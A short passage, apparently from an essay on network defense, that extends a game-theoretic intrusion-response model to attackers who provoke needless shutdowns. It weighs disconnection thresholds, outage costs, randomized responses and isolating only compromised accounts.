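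Hammar and Stadler's game doesn't cover this case. The attacker gains when the defender acts needlessly, so it has some reason to want that, but it can't create false alerts before an intrusion begins. Once the intrusion has begun, the defender is rewarded for every action against it, so even a shutdown the intruder deliberately provoked would count as a success for the defender.

A separate management path makes it less rewarding for an attacker to provoke a disconnection. If the operator keeps control after disconnecting, each forced outage costs $0.5 million instead of an expected $2.5 million, and the threshold returns to 3.3%. Disconnecting after a decoy alarm would then remain worthwhile until the chance of a saboteur reached about 12%.

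Making the response less predictable may also help. In Hammar and Stadler's game, the defender's learned strategy acts with some probability instead of at an exact point, so an attacker who sees every alert still can't be sure which one will close the gateway. The operator can also start by disconnecting only the account or machine that touched the decoy. A saboteur would then have to break into several accounts or machines to cause a general outage, and each attempt would give staff more evidence of what the saboteur wanted.
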